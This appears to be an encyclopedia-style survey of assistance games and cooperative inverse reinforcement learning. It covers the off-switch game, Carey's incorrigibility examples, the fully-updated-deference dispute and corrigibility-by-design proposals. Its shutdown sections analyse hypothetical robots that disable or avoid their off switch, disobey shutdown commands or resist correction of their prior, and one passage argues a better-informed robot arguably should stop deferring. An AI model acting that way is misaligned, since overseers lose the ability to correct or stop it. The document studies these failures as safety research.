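The July 2026 paper by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, replies that control matters as well as accuracy, and that a pragmatic robot gives the human more of it. Its example is the block-building game, in which the human wants either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the first shape and a literal robot gives it a prior probability of 0.25. Her best move raises this only to 0.4, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Making her more rational would not help, since 0.4 is already the figure for a perfectly rational human. A pragmatic robot, which reads the same move as a signal, builds what she wants.

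The block game also shows how this argument fits with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose the prior is accurate, so people want the first shape a quarter of the time. The literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is right 75% of the time whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot is right every time with people who teach. With people who don't, it is right only 62.5% of the time, because half of those who want the second shape happen to start at the side. These results match the ranking, and the pragmatic robot is right more often overall once more than a third of people teach.

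If the prior is wrong and this person always wants the first shape, the literal robot fails her every time. The pragmatic robot always succeeds, even if she has never thought about teaching, because placing a block at the side is her only sensible move. The pragmatic robot may misread someone who wants the second shape if she starts at the side, but she can prevent that by starting on top. Average accuracy under a correct prior does not capture the pragmatic robot's advantage here.

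It is unclear how far the result extends. The paper has no participants, considers only two placements, and leaves out other ways a person might object. Its explanation of why the human would signal is also fragile in exactly the cases where the literal robot fails. If she pictured a literal robot that never made mistakes, she would expect the second shape whatever she did and would have no reason to prefer either placement. Lazarski and Fisac assume she pictures a robot that sometimes errs, so for each goal one placement is slightly better. A perfectly rational human would act on even the slightest advantage, but real people may not.

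### Houses in Minecraft

Most of these games have fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types (counting air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair earns 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses 1 for each mistake.

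The researchers first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did badly on it. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the result and reward of each move, and here both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. So AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the block that belongs at each location, and the search uses these predictions. The network also suggests moves and estimates how well the rest of the game will go.

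An assistant's helpfulness depended heavily on the human model used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Models that simply maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%, and the assistants trained with these models were the least helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that imitates the recorded players and adds some planning. These results suggest that CIRL's optimal policy pairs, which assume a perfectly rational human, may work poorly with real people.

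For comparison, they trained another assistant to imitate a human helper. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, the stage of language model training that comes before RLHF. The middle columns of the table show results from simulation, and the last column shows results from a study with 16 participants.

| Assistant | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rated by people (1–5) |
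|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation-trained | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order, without knowing which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others like them.

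This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce something people find useful, though 16 people is a small sample and the 90% confidence interval on the 3.1 is plus or minus 0.4. It is weaker evidence for CIRL in particular, because the assistant is a best response to a fixed human model, as in the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, and nobody solved for the human's strategy. Any teaching the assistant learned to use came from the recorded players.

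The study also does not show that assistance games beat RLHF, although Laidlaw and colleagues present them as an alternative to it. They did not run full RLHF, because it usually requires people to compare single responses, and it is hard to judge whether one step left is more helpful than one step up. The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak comparison too. It was trained on 10,000 simulated sessions to predict what builders do, but it had only nine recorded sessions to learn how a helper behaves.

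### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work, and suggested having one model play the user and another judge whether the task was done. Other groups have since built assistance games in language. In a real conversation nobody can list the possible goals beforehand, a problem that worried Hadfield-Menell in 2021. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, presents a method for this case. A language model proposes goals as the conversation goes on, drops those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest.

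Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the framework to the choice between asking a question and acting at once. Their assistant keeps a short weighted list of what the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking first is then worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong guess, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should act at once.

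On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models decide whether to ask, the models generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased. Language models also played the users in all these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but how well the method works with real users is still unknown.

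Dragan has also worked on an approach that doesn't infer a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, whatever those are, and to let her take over when an important decision comes up. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

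## Reception and the dispute over shutdown

Russell made assistance games the core of his proposal for controlling superintelligent AI. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. A CIRL robot follows all three. In the book, Russell claimed much more for the idea than he and his co-authors had in 2016, when they defined a problem and solved small examples of it. He argued that machines built on these principles would stay under human control even if they became far more capable than people.

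Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, made a more technical case for assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They compared it with a two-stage approach, in which a system first learns a reward from human feedback and then acts on it. In one example, a robot must bake a pie for someone who is busy and hasn't said which filling she wants. An assistant can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling once she is free. A two-stage system can't plan this way, because it finishes learning before it starts to act. These examples came from small simulated worlds, and industry adopted the two-stage approach in RLHF, where developers train a reward model on people's judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Scale was one obstacle for assistance games, which were small before the Minecraft work of Laidlaw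 and colleagues.

The 2016 paper also shaped how researchers define value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers from a literature search that ran to November 2023. They call the CIRL paper "influential" and say it is probably why some researchers treat alignment as coordinating objective functions. They found the field's definitions inconsistent and often shallow, and some papers gave none. They define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Every term in CIRL's definition is exact, but the definition covers one person with a settled goal, so it leaves out much of what McKinlay and colleagues want a definition to include.

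Hadfield-Menell was more cautious than Russell. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and said that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. Such a system has to track its uncertainty about what people want, and he thought existing methods could not do this well enough for a system powerful enough to be a threat. He expected some short-term benefits, such as recommender systems that aim for more than clicks. In the longer term, he thought the theory would mainly be useful for showing which research to prioritize, above all better estimates of uncertainty about people's goals.

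### The off-switch game

The best-known application of CIRL concerns whether a robot would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. Earlier work had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

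In their game, the robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to object, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because waiting has the higher expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

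The result holds only if her decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning were equally likely to shut the robot down whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would only risk losing the expected 2. The result also depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.01. In general, a robot that favours its plan will defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

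Sometimes this is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also used a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

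Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U, so its slope π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because her decision responds to the plan's value, and the second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

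A designer could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can make the robot less useful. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. The evidence supports 99% confidence that the action is good, but the designer sets the robot's confidence at 60%, and the human errs 30% of the time. The robot then defers, which is worth 6.9 on average, when acting would have been worth 9.8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

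### A mistake in the reward

The proof assumes that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In this field, a "corrigible" system is one that accepts correction, including being switched off.

In Carey's first example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But in one game out of ten, the robot's code contains a sign error, and it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so no evidence about θ can lead the robot to choose the safe action.

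Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot also prefers 2 or 54 to the 0 it would get for shutting down. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the human's average payoff per game by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so she expects to lose overall, whatever she recommends.

Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown command. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can give the command, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward. The robot will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so,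 for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work. A defender can add that any method fails if programmed wrongly. Carey answers that people need a shutdown button precisely when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the parts most likely to be broken. He wanted a small module, simple enough to verify, that would work despite large errors elsewhere, and he thought CIRL could accommodate one. Carey's argument seems stronger for an emergency switch.

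Testing the robot's model before trusting it only partly helps. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that a robot obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the human's choices, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey imagined a robot that cannot tell good actions from bad ones and always performs the bad one. It would predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test and then do harm indefinitely.

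### Nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, raised an objection that applies even if the code has no bugs. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains it. Suppose a robot is considering three possible goals. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers running for the off switch, and concludes that the correct goal must be the second or the third, which it considers equally likely.

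This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. The robot could achieve 10 on either goal if it knew which was right, but only 5 by dividing its effort between them. The humans know the right goal and would achieve 6 without the robot. Shutting down is therefore worth 6 and carrying on is worth 5, so the robot lets them switch it off, even though it is more capable than they are. But if the robot can foresee learning the right goal later, it has a reason to resist shutdown, because blocking the switch, learning the goal and then pursuing it is worth 10.

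Arbital explains why designers can't secure deference by making the robot believe that it can never find out the goal. The robot defers only because it expects people's behaviour to follow the true goal, and if their behaviour does follow it, the robot can learn the goal by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in their conclusion, writing that a robot with other sources of information may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as dependent on the information architecture as well as on calibration.

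Resistance is not obviously bad in this example. The payoff of 10 is also worth 10 to the humans, so pressing the switch would be a mistake. A robot that really knows better than they do is like the car with the toddler, and arguably should stop deferring to them.

This defence fails if the true goal is a fourth one that the robot never considered. Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, so the robot will interpret every protest as evidence for one of the three goals on its list. Once it settles on one, it will still expect a payoff of 10, while the humans may get nothing or much worse. It will also resist any attempt to correct its prior, for the same reason that it resists shutdown. The robot can't tell whether it knows better than the humans or has a bad prior, and people need the switch in the second case.

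Scott Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this question in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that the argument assumes a robot that is certain of something very wrong, which could happen only if its designers gave every better alternative a probability of zero. He added that if the prior missed the true goal only slightly, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than on their own. Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected that, for any rule people now know how to write, the robot's average estimate at that point would be disastrously far from what they value. He said that a robot with a perfect rule would still not let people switch it off, although they would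 not need to.

Russell also argued that the robot would still defer. "Do nothing and keep observing" is itself a plan, so the robot should propose it and let the human decide, unless it is sure the plan is harmless. This follows from the theorem only if the human is reliable enough. A robot that is 99% sure it should keep observing, and thinks the human would wrongly stop it 5% of the time, will not ask the human to decide.

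The dispute also concerned feasibility. Developers don't write a deep learning system's reasoning by hand, so Alexander asked where they would put the uncertainty. Russell pointed out that systems such as AlphaZero combine learning with conventional search. Yudkowsky accepted this for sharply defined settings, but not for goals about the outside world. AssistanceZero later showed that the combination can work in Minecraft, but this doesn't resolve his objection because the game's designers can specify every possible block.

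Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky is right if a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. Nobody has shown that a prior broad enough to rule this out can be built. Hadfield-Menell's own worry about rewards that a robot never considers somewhat supports Yudkowsky's side.

### More rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game also lasts only one round, so the robot loses nothing by shutting down after the human rejects its plan. Suppose it has a second plan, and each plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the human orders a shutdown, the robot learns that the first plan is bad. But staying on to propose the second is worth 6 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot disobeys. This is a fairly mild failure because the robot doesn't carry out the rejected plan.

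A third reply, "wait", solves this particular problem. A rational human would use it whenever some other plan was worth hearing, so the robot could infer from a shutdown command that no remaining plan was better than shutting down. But the human then has to judge everything the robot might do in future, and people make more mistakes about long, complicated plans. These mistakes raise e, which gives the robot more reason to overrule her.

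The robot could make the human's job easier by asking about one small step at a time. Each question takes some of her time, but the original game ignores this. In the example with 60% confidence, asking a faultless human improves the expected result from 2 to 6, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption reduces the result by less than 4. At 99% confidence, asking improves the expected result only from 9.8 to 9.9, so the robot will act without asking if the interruption would reduce the result by more than 0.1.

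Most people would want an assistant to act without asking when it is confident, since one that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. But this is safe only if the robot's confidence is justified, and a robot with a bad prior may fail to ask when it most needs to.

### Ranking deference above the task

In all these cases, the robot defers only when it calculates that deferring will produce more reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which Nayebi first posted in July 2025, instead makes deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi's robot has five goals, in descending order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Each goal has a separate score, and Nayebi chooses the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

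Suppose the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting gains 2 × 43 = 86. Truthfulness, reversibility and the task could together add at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 in favor of acting without approval. The robot therefore waits, however confident it is in its plan and however often the human makes mistakes.

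This comes close to the small, checkable module that Carey wanted, because a programmer can verify a rule that rewards waiting far more easily than a theory of human preferences. The second and fourth goals also address Carey's example of a robot that avoided its switch, because they penalise actions that change the chance that the switch will work. Nayebi proves that if the robot learns its goals imperfectly, the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the error. This bound covers small errors, but a sign error in the deference score would still reverse the robot's behaviour.

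Nayebi proves that a corrigible robot can do net harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee that his robot does no net harm on average, he has to assume that the human switches it off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. If an inattentive human approved a harmful plan, the robot would carry it out.

Deference also loses more value when the robot knows better than the human. If the robot's plan is 99% likely to be good and the human errs 30% of the time, Nayebi's robot waits and gets an expected value of 6.9, while the robot in the original game would act and get 9.8. A designer who makes the robot too uncertain causes the same loss, but Nayebi's robot can defer while keeping accurate beliefs.
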